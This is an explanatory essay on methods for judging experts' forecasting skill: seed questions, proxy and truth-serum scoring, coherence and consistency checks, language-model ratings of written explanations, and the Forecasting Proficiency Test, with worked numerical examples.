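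Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. The usual practice is to average the experts' middle figures. Cooke and colleagues report that averaging the experts' whole distributions and taking the middle of the result improved on this by 46% with equal weights and 65% with performance weights. This means the usual practice had errors 1.46 and 1.65 times as large, so the two methods cut errors by 32% and 39%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, and weighting by performance cut the remaining error by only about 12%. For the beef question, averaging the 48 middle figures gave 533, while both ways of combining the distributions came close to the true value of 200.

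In a different test, the researchers checked whether experts differ in skill. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between people. If the original differences were luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that the differences could still be noise in about a fifth of panels.

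This is good evidence that experts differ, but Cooke writes that ten seed questions are enough to detect only gross differences. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers recalculated the experts' weights using different sets of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received all of the weight with some sets and none with others. Seed questions can therefore help an employer spot people like Expert C, but not choose between two people who both did well.

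In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues support weighting experts by performance. They report that opponents think stable differences between experts are too hard to measure for such weights to be worthwhile. They also advise against weighting experts by citations, self-ratings or colleagues' ratings. An assessor without seed questions would do better to weight everyone equally.

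Clemen also asked whether the method rewards honest answers to every question. It is guaranteed to reward honesty only over a long series of questions and with a fixed cut-off. Cooke accepts that the rule is no longer strictly proper if the assessor chooses the cut-off after seeing the answers. An expert would probably find this hard to exploit, because the chosen cut-off depends on what the other experts say.

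### Whether near-term accuracy carries over

The validation studies show that experts' performance on some seed questions predicts their performance on others, but they can't show that it predicts performance on the question the client cares about, because the answer to that question is seldom known in time.

The long-range nuclear and border forecasts offer some help in scoring experts before outcomes are known. Nuclear specialists were slightly more accurate than non-specialists over five years and further ahead over 25. The two groups were equally accurate on borders throughout. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people who do better early on lose accuracy more slowly. That fits Tetlock's main study, where people who did well on short-term questions also did well on questions a few years ahead. But two subjects are too few to establish a rule about 25-year forecasts.

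Even if skill carries over perfectly, a short test may not detect the part of it that matters. Suppose a certain kind of country has a 3% chance of breaking up each year, or 53% over 25 years. One expert knows this, and another thinks the chance is 1% a year, or 22% over 25 years. On one-year questions, both experts say a breakup is very unlikely, and both are nearly always right. By the formula used earlier for sample sizes, an assessor would need about 2,300 independent one-year questions for an 80% chance of detecting the better expert's lead. About 80 questions would be enough if each covered 25 years, but the assessor would have to wait that long for the outcomes.

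A good record is also little help on a question where good and bad forecasters agree. The nuclear specialists scored better than non-specialists on nuclear war up to 2022, but the two groups' average forecasts were almost the same for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%). Favouring the group with the better record therefore barely changes the estimate for 2097.

Seed questions are more useful if they depend on the same causes as the long-range question. For a 25-year forecast about nuclear weapons, an assessor could ask which countries will expel inspectors or start enriching uranium within two years. These events are more common than bomb tests, so scores build up faster, and forecasting them requires the same knowledge. A question about next month's oil price would mainly test a different skill.

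Sometimes it is possible but expensive to check how forecasts turned out. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of experts who forecast whether ten scientific studies will hold up when repeated. The assessor can repeat one study at random and score only that forecast. Since the experts don't know which study the assessor will choose, they still get the best expected score by answering honestly on all ten.

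None of this works for the largest risks. If an expert is paid for accuracy only when humanity survives, the expert earns the most by putting the chance of extinction at zero, whatever they believe. Lehmann notes the same problem when a company asks staff to estimate its chance of bankruptcy but couldn't pay them if it went bankrupt.

### Why other forecasts can stand in for the truth

When no outcome is coming, an assessor can score an expert by the gap between the expert's forecast and a stand-in, such as the average of other people's forecasts. Let q be the true chance of an event, p the expert's forecast and s the stand-in. If E is the average over many questions, then

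E(p − s)² = E(p − q)² + E(s − q)² − 2E[(p − q)(s − q)].

E(p − q)² is the expert's real error, which the assessor wants to know. The stand-in's error, E(s − q)², is the same for every expert, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The last term is zero if the stand-in is unbiased and its errors are independent of the expert's. In that case, the expert with the smallest expected squared gap to the stand-in also has the smallest expected squared error.

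The ordinary quadratic score works for the same reason, because an outcome of 0 or 1 is an unbiased but very noisy stand-in for the true chance. A good average of forecasts could be much less noisy. In the earlier sample-size example, the assessor needed 660 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the better forecaster's lead. With an unbiased stand-in that was typically off by 0.1, about 31 questions would be enough.

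This advantage disappears if the stand-in is biased. Suppose its average error is B, the expert's average error is β, and their errors are otherwise independent. The last term is then −2Bβ, so an expert who errs in the same direction as the stand-in gets a better score than they deserve. If the true chance of some disaster is 10% and the crowd says 2%, an expert who correctly says 10% has a squared gap of 0.0064 from the crowd, while one who says 3% has a squared gap of 0.0001 and so scores better.

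Averaging more people's forecasts cancels their separate mistakes but not their shared ones, and people who read the same newspapers will share many. Still, in the nuclear and border exercises, the average forecast beat most individuals over every period, and averaging helped most over 25 years. The assessor should leave the expert's own forecast out of the average, because otherwise the expert's error appears on both sides of the comparison.

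For quantities such as costs or deaths, the median of experts' estimates is a safer stand-in for the outcome than the average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts sometimes make extremely large errors on such questions, and uses simulated data to show that the average may never stabilize, however many experts the assessor adds.

### Proxy scoring, reciprocal scoring and truth serum

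In *proxy scoring*, the assessor applies the quadratic score, or another proper score, to the gap between each person's forecast and the average of everyone else's. If people think that the others are answering honestly and that the average will be closer to the truth than their own forecast, it makes sense for them to give their honest estimate. Lehmann cites a study of unlikely events in which people scored this way forecast significantly better than people who were simply asked for their views, and about as well as people scored on outcomes.

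But proxy scores give people with private information a reason to hide it. Suppose a diplomat has heard of a planned coup and puts the chance at 60%, while everyone else says 10%. The diplomat gets a better proxy score by saying 10%. This is a serious drawback for anyone who consults experts to learn things that others don't know.

In *reciprocal scoring*, the assessor divides people into separate groups and rewards each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's median. Colluding is harder for a whole group than for two people, and private information may spread through a group's discussion and move its median.

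In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues tested a version of this on 1,284 people recruited online, who worked on ten forecasting tasks. Some received no reward for accuracy, some were scored on outcomes, and some were told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a group of superforecasters. Lehmann reports that the people predicting superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the unrewarded group. They were slightly less accurate than those scored on outcomes, but the difference could have been luck, and they spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources.

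These results are promising, but as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the answers of people they had good reason to think were better than themselves. Two groups of equally skilled experts might put less effort into finding the truth and more into guessing each other's habits. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many deaths various Covid policies would prevent, which no one can observe directly. Their medians were fairly similar, which shows that the method can produce consistent answers, but those answers may still be wrong.

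In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. Their score has two parts, one for predicting those shares well and one for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of experts say that a treaty will last until 2100, when the typical prediction was 25%. Everyone who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for their answer. The other 60% said no, when the typical prediction was 75%, so they score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

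The method assumes that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. If you think the treaty will last, you should expect others to underestimate how many people agree with you, so you should also expect your honest answer to score best. This holds only if everyone else answers honestly and people started from the same beliefs before getting their own information. The method also needs a large group, and an answer that is more common than people predicted can still be false.

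Most experiments on the truth serum have barely tested the scoring rule. Researchers usually tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it often works. In one experiment, people with no real money at stake said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity. People who had to pay gave 44%, and people who were told that the truth serum would reward honesty said they would give 47%. The method is useful for surveys of behaviour, where people know the answer and may be tempted to lie, but a political expert can give an honest forecast for 2050 and still be wrong.

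These methods can also backfire. In a repeated game that paid people for matching one another's reports, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people paid a fixed fee were more truthful. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that there is too little evidence to recommend using them yet. An assessor could still question experts whose forecasts differ from a good crowd's. An expert who gives 60% when the crowd gives 10% should be able to explain the difference, and the explanation may be more useful than the score.

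### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between superforecasters and specialists, began in 2022. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts on some questions. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged the groups, and finally showed participants what other groups had said. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage.

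*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of debate hardly changed anyone's mind. Specialists remained more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The table shows the median final forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years.

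| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The gap was far wider for extinction. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction from new biological dangers about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In his model, whether faster scientific progress is good for humanity can depend on which group is right.

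The people who best predicted others' answers gave much lower chances of human extinction than the rest. This is some evidence that the lower figures are closer to the truth, because predicting other people's answers takes care and an understanding of opposing arguments. But the same result could easily have arisen even if the higher figures were right.

One reason is that people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median forecast is 2%, and everyone predicts that the median is halfway between its true value and their own forecast. Someone whose own forecast is 2% will predict the median exactly, while someone whose own forecast is 20% will predict 11%. The first person looks like a much better judge of others, although both have the same bias and neither has shown any knowledge of extinction.

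An expert's score also depends on which crowd they are compared with. Suppose one person gives the engineered pandemic a 5% chance by 2100 and another gives it 10%. The first is closer to the superforecasters' median of 4%, but the second is closer to the specialists' 10.25%. If one group is biased, scoring people against it will favour those who share the bias, and the debate did not show which group, if either, was biased.

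Near-term outcomes haven't shown which group is right either, because the two groups have been about equally accurate overall so far. The pandemic question for 2030 will probably add almost no evidence. Both groups said that such a pandemic almost certainly wouldn't happen, so if it doesn't, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to only 50.2%.

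A better test would use resolved questions to check whether people who were good at predicting others were also more accurate, after allowing for how close their own views were to the group's. If they were, their skill at predicting others would be a sign of good judgement. The assessor would still have to assume that this judgement extends to extinction, which has no past cases to test it on.

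## How to judge experts by their consistency and reasoning

Scoring experts against other forecasters works only if the other forecasters are roughly right. An assessor who has neither known outcomes nor reliable forecasters for comparison can still look for faults in the expert's answers, such as forecasts that contradict one another, different answers to the same case, or weak written reasoning. How much these faults should count depends on how well they predict accuracy in settings where researchers could measure it.

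### Forecasts that contradict one another

The simplest coherence tests check that an expert's probabilities for all the alternatives add up to 1, and that the expert doesn't rate a coup followed by a debt default as more likely than a coup.

Other contradictions are harder to spot. An expert who gives the ruling party an 80% chance of winning and inflation a 70% chance of falling has to put the chance of both between 50% and 70%. It can't be above 70%, because both can happen only if inflation falls. It can't be below 50%, because the chance that the party loses or inflation doesn't fall is at most 20% plus 30%.

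An assessor can calculate how much a contradiction will worsen an expert's score before the outcome is known. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that the next prime minister will come from Party A and a 30% chance that they will come from Party B. Asked separately, the expert gives a 60% chance that they will come from one of the two, although the first two answers imply 90%. The closest consistent answers are 50%, 20% and 70%. The table shows the total quadratic score on the three questions.

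| Next prime minister | Original forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| From Party A | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| From Party B | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| From another party | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The correction improves the score by 0.03 whoever wins. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If we plot the three forecasts as a point in space, every possible outcome lies on the flat surface where the first two numbers add up to the third. The correction moves the forecasts onto that surface at a right angle. The squared distance from the original forecasts to any outcome is therefore the squared distance from the corrected forecasts plus the squared length of the correction, which is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03.

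But 0.03 is small compared with the corrected score, which still ranges from 0.38 to 0.98. Only better knowledge of the country's politics would reliably reduce that score.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, measured how incoherent people were by the length of this correction. They reanalysed data from 58 psychology students who had answered questions on 60 topics, such as who first set foot on the moon. The students gave separate probabilities that it was Neil Armstrong, that it wasn't, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. Giving more weight to coherent students cut the error of the group's average answer by up to 21%.

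The method worked better when the related questions were far apart. Anyone who knows the rules can make the numbers add up when the questions come one after another. With dozens of other questions in between, people forget what they said, and those who know the answer are more likely to give numbers that still add up. An assessor should therefore scatter related questions through a long list or ask them on different days.

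Ignorant people can also give coherent answers. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first will do so, as will someone who says 50% to both "it was Armstrong" and "it wasn't". In a separate set of probability puzzles with 2,858 participants, four people answered 50% to everything, and methods that heavily favoured coherent people sometimes gave those four most of the weight. The prime minister questions would catch this habit, because two answers of 50% should add up to 100%, not 50%.

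Collins and colleagues also tested whether students who were coherent on other topics were more accurate on a new one. Coherence on other topics predicted accuracy only slightly, and hardly at all when the related questions had been next to each other, so coherence on the moon questions mostly reflected knowledge of the moon.

Testing people on the rules of probability seems more useful. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply them in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. In three forecasting tournaments, scores on the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait they measured. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s had found little connection between coherence and accuracy, but Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small. The older coherence scores also let opposite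 errors cancel out, so someone whose probabilities added up to 120% on one question and 80% on the next could look perfectly coherent.

### Different answers to the same case

Many expert judgements, such as a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk, have no related judgements they could contradict. The assessor can instead test consistency by showing the expert some cases twice. *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 27 family doctors estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. The doctors' two estimates for the same case differed by more than 10 percentage points 38% of the time.

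An expert can be perfectly consistent by giving every case the same answer. The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio*, which the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed in 2003, therefore also measures how well the expert tells cases apart. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, define it for numerical answers as

ratio = mean square between cases / mean square within repeated answers to the same case.

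Statisticians call this the F-ratio. Suppose two experts rate the risk of a coup in three countries from 0 to 100, and rate each country twice.

| Expert | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Between cases | Within cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20, 30 | 50, 60 | 80, 90 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
| Erratic | 40, 60 | 45, 65 | 50, 70 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |

The steady expert's averages for the three countries are 25, 55 and 85. These differ from the overall average of 55 by 30, 0 and 30, and the squared gaps add up to 1,800. The assessor multiplies this by two, because there are two ratings per country, and divides by two, the number of countries minus one, which gives 1,800 again. Within countries, every rating is 5 away from its country's average, so the six squared gaps add up to 150. Dividing by three, the number of repeated ratings, gives 50.

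With only three cases, an expert whose ratings were pure noise would score above 9.55 about 5% of the time. With twenty cases rated twice, the score that noise would exceed that often falls to about 2.1. The assessor also has to give every expert the same cases, because some, such as Norway and a country in civil war, are easy for anyone to tell apart. Repeated cases should be far apart or slightly disguised, so that the expert doesn't remember the earlier answer.

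An assessor doesn't need outcomes to calculate how much inconsistency, like incoherence, worsens an expert's score. If an expert's probabilities vary at random around some average answer, their variance adds directly to the expected quadratic score. If the erratic expert's ratings were percentage chances, the within-case figure of 200 would be a variance of 0.02, which would worsen the expected score by the same amount. Averaging two independent answers to each question would halve that effect.

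The ratio doesn't measure the rest of the expert's error. An expert who rated countries by the length of their names could score 36 as easily as one who had studied their armies. The steady expert would still score 36 after reversing the order of the countries or dividing every rating by ten. The ratio therefore can't detect someone who has the risks backwards or exaggerates all of them. Larrick and Feiler make the same point in *Expertise in Decision Making* with an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars but whose predictions have nothing to do with what happens.

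Weiss and Shanteau accept this and describe a high ratio as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. Weiss and colleagues tested how closely the ratio follows accuracy, using two tasks with known right answers. Twenty students added and multiplied in their heads under time pressure, with each problem appearing twice, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine places. The correlation between ranking by the ratio and ranking by accuracy was 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. Both figures are very uncertain because so few people took part. The golfers' true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

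Arithmetic and golf are also favourable tests. A student trying to add two numbers is at least using the right numbers, whereas a political expert may consistently attend to the wrong things. Results in professional settings are mixed. The ratio was higher for trained ergonomists than for other professionals who judge the same injury risks, and it rose as trainee air traffic controllers practised on a simulator. But in the first of two studies in Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins's *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, the ratio did not differ significantly between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the dangers of flying in various kinds of weather. The ratio may not have measured what the pilots knew, or flying experience may not improve this kind of judgement.

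### Whether superforecasters do better on these checks

Mellers and colleagues gave such checks to people whose accuracy they already knew. They ran two online surveys, six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournament and 92 University of Pennsylvania undergraduates. The second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively. Some of the forecasters took both.

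In both surveys, people read statements such as that China was "likely" to seize a disputed shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014. They gave the number they thought best matched the phrase, and the lowest and highest numbers they thought plausible. The surveys used five phrases, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain", and five events. The researchers counted people as consistent if they gave a phrase much the same number for every event and their range of plausible numbers was narrow. They measured how well people told phrases apart by the gap between their numbers for "almost certain" and "almost impossible".

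The event changed the meaning of a phrase about equally in all three groups. But superforecasters gave narrower ranges than the other groups in five of ten comparisons in the first survey and in all ten in the second. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. Superforecasters also put the two extreme phrases further apart.

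These are weak signs of good judgement, because an overconfident person who reads "almost certain" as exactly 100% and "almost impossible" as exactly 0% would get the best possible score. The researchers concede there is little reason in principle to call a wider gap better.

The coherence tasks had correct answers. The first survey included three puzzles about gathering evidence. In one, people had to work out which of two teams had sent a coded message, using two of four available records. To learn anything reliable, they had to look up the same feature, such as the cipher, for both teams rather than two features of one team. In another, they judged which of two medical tests would be more informative. In the third, they decided whether to run a test that couldn't change the treatment.

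The second survey had five problems that required Bayes's rule. In one, 10 of every 1,000 engine parts are cracked. A scanner flags 9 of those 10 and also flags 10 of the 990 sound parts, so a flagged part has a 9 in 19 chance, or 47%, of being cracked. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave the right answer.

| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
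| Choosing useful records | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choosing the better medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Refusing a pointless test | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Bayes: engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Bayes: die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Bayes: breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Bayes: cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Bayes: HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters had the highest percentage on every task. The differences on the records puzzle could have been luck, and so could their lead over regular forecasters on the pointless test. On the Bayes problems, they were clearly ahead of both other groups. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were about as far off as others who got it wrong, so their advantage was that more of them knew Bayes' rule or thought to use it.

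Part of that advantage may come from the tournament, because the superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the regular forecasters in this comparison had worked alone and received no training in probability. Comparing elite forecasters with students also makes the checks look more powerful than they would be among applicants for the same job.

Coherence, consistency and telling phrases apart were only loosely related across people. Their correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20, so a person's result on one check is a weak guide to their results on the others. A combined score worked better than the separate checks, and correlated 0.46 with being a superforecaster in the first survey and 0.60 in the second.

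Mellers and colleagues estimate that these figures would rise to 0.73 and 0.84 if the combined scores contained no measurement error, and suggest that good judgement may be more of a single skill than psychologists had thought. The lower figures matter more to an employer, who has only the scores that contain this error. The size of the adjustment implies that error made up about half of the variation in the combined scores. A longer set of tasks would reduce the error.

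### Scoring written explanations

Most experts would rather write a memo than solve puzzles. In a 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to rate forecasters' explanations. They also tested how much writing an assessor needs and whether the ratings might mislead.

The researchers kept only the first explanation each person wrote for a yes-or-no question, and dropped any under ten words, since many were stock phrases. Half of the rest had 35 words or fewer. They gave GPT-4o the question and the forecast as well as the explanation. It rated 60 patterns, and LASSO, the statistical method that chose the weights, dropped those that added little, leaving 20 in the formula for comparing people. Explanations that matched the forecast raised a person's score most. Oversimplifying lowered it most, and ignoring similar past cases also lowered it a lot.

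A single explanation is a weak guide to accuracy. Its score correlated at only 0.19 with the accuracy of its forecast, while people's average scores correlated at 0.51 with their accuracy over at least ten questions. By the rough conversion used for personal traits, choosing by score would pick the better of two forecasts about 56% of the time, and the better of two forecasters about 67% of the time. An employer should therefore ask for ten short explanations on different questions rather than one polished essay.

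The model might have recognised events from 2011 to 2015 and given higher ratings to explanations that had turned out right. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the result, because the formula predicted people's accuracy almost as well in the researchers' second dataset. The questions in that dataset resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended.

Human readers were much worse than the formula at judging single explanations from the tournament, with a correlation of 0.07 against 0.23. In the 2025 data they were slightly better, with 0.19 against 0.16. The formula was better at comparing people in both datasets, though its lead in the tournament could have been luck. Human readers also disagreed a lot with each other. The average correlation between two people who had rated at least 100 of the same tournament explanations was 0.33, so an employer who relies on readers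 needs several of them.

The biggest risk is that experts will learn to tailor their explanations to the formula. The tournament's volunteers could not have done this, because they wrote theirs years before the formula existed. An expert whose salary depends on the score could add a base rate and remove words like "certainly" without changing the forecast, and a language model could make the same edits in seconds.

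Training can change how forecasters explain their forecasts without making them much more accurate. In an experiment in the tournament, Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers randomly assigned to training in probability with 199 who weren't. The trained group wrote more, and their explanations contained more statistical reasoning and more facts, even after allowing for length, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

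The training may still have helped. Chang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy in the tournament as a whole, and a comparison of about 400 people could easily miss a benefit of up to a fifth of a standard deviation. But the training changed people's writing enough for the model to detect, while any gain in accuracy was too small to detect. An employer who used the explanations to measure progress would have judged the training more successful than the forecasts justified.

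Nobody in this study was trying to raise their score, so we don't know how well the measure would work if experts did try. An assessor can reduce the risk of experts gaming it by scoring memos they wrote before hearing about the test, or by asking for a spoken explanation with follow-up questions. The assessor can also keep comparing the scores with the experts' accuracy on questions that resolve. If the scores rise and accuracy doesn't, the assessor should stop using the scores.

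### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The answer to a problem is harder to fake than the style of a memo. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-hour test designed to find accurate forecasters without waiting months for a tournament. The test combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions about quantities, for which people give several estimates, from low to high. The assessor learns more from these estimates than from a yes-or-no answer, because the outcome shows how far off each one was.

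*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* reports how well reasoning tasks predicted forecasting accuracy in the same project. The researchers gave a large set of tasks to 170 people recruited on Facebook, and later to another 1,194. The tasks included number series, pattern puzzles, problems with tempting wrong answers, and questions on updating a probability after new evidence. The combined scores correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 in the smaller group and about 0.67 in the larger one, much higher than the 0.31 for the Good Judgment Project's combined tests among its volunteers. The newer groups probably varied more in ability, and the researchers chose tasks that measure reasoning with numbers and probabilities, which may explain the higher correlations.

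The whole set took about 103 minutes, but six quick tasks took only 17 minutes and still had a correlation of 0.61 in the smaller group. One of the most useful was a test of *denominator neglect*, the tendency to prefer a 9 in 100 chance to a 1 in 10 chance because nine sounds like more than one. The researchers also simulated software that chose each person's next task based on their results so far. It gave most people the tasks in a similar order, so a small organisation could use a fixed list.

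*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the complete test explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The reasoning tasks alone explain about 45%. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, which supports using these tasks instead of an ordinary IQ test.

The top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. But only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top quarter would turn away the other third. The reasoning tasks also reveal more about weak forecasters than strong ones. A commentary with the same title, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, also notes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters.

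The main limitation for someone hiring a specialist is the subject matter. The project used questions about economics, politics and entertainment that ordinary people could understand. A high score suggests that a candidate can extrapolate a trend and handle probabilities, but it doesn't show whether they know anything about the Ethiopian army or can forecast events decades away.

### Which checks can rule experts out and which can rank them

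Coherence checks on an expert's forecasts and the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio can only rule people out. They measure errors that make forecasts worse whatever the outcome, so a bad result shows a real fault. A good result doesn't show skill at forecasting, because an astrologer could score as well as a good analyst. If two experts pass, the assessor has no reason to prefer the one whose probabilities add up more exactly or whose ratio is 36 instead of 20.

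A bad result alone should rarely disqualify an expert. More than half of the superforecasters got the engine problem wrong, so an employer who rejected everyone who failed it would lose most of the best forecasters. It is fairer to show experts their contradictions and let them revise. But an expert is a poor choice for any job that involves probabilities if they can't see why a coup followed by a default is less likely than a coup, or if they keep giving very different answers to the same file.

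You can rank people by their scores on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, because researchers have checked those scores against accuracy across the whole range. You can also rank people by the average score of ten or more written explanations, as long as the writers aren't trying to raise it. The probability questionnaire of Ho and colleagues also looks suitable for ranking.

These rankings work best when the people being ranked differ widely. With a correlation of 0.67, an employer who used the reasoning tasks to choose between two random members of the public would pick the better forecaster about 73% of the time. Professional experts are more alike, and if their test scores varied half as much as the public's, the correlation would fall to about 0.41 and the success rate to about 63%. A ministry could reasonably use the test to cut fifty applicants to ten, but it should choose among the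 ten by their accuracy on seed questions from the field they will advise on.
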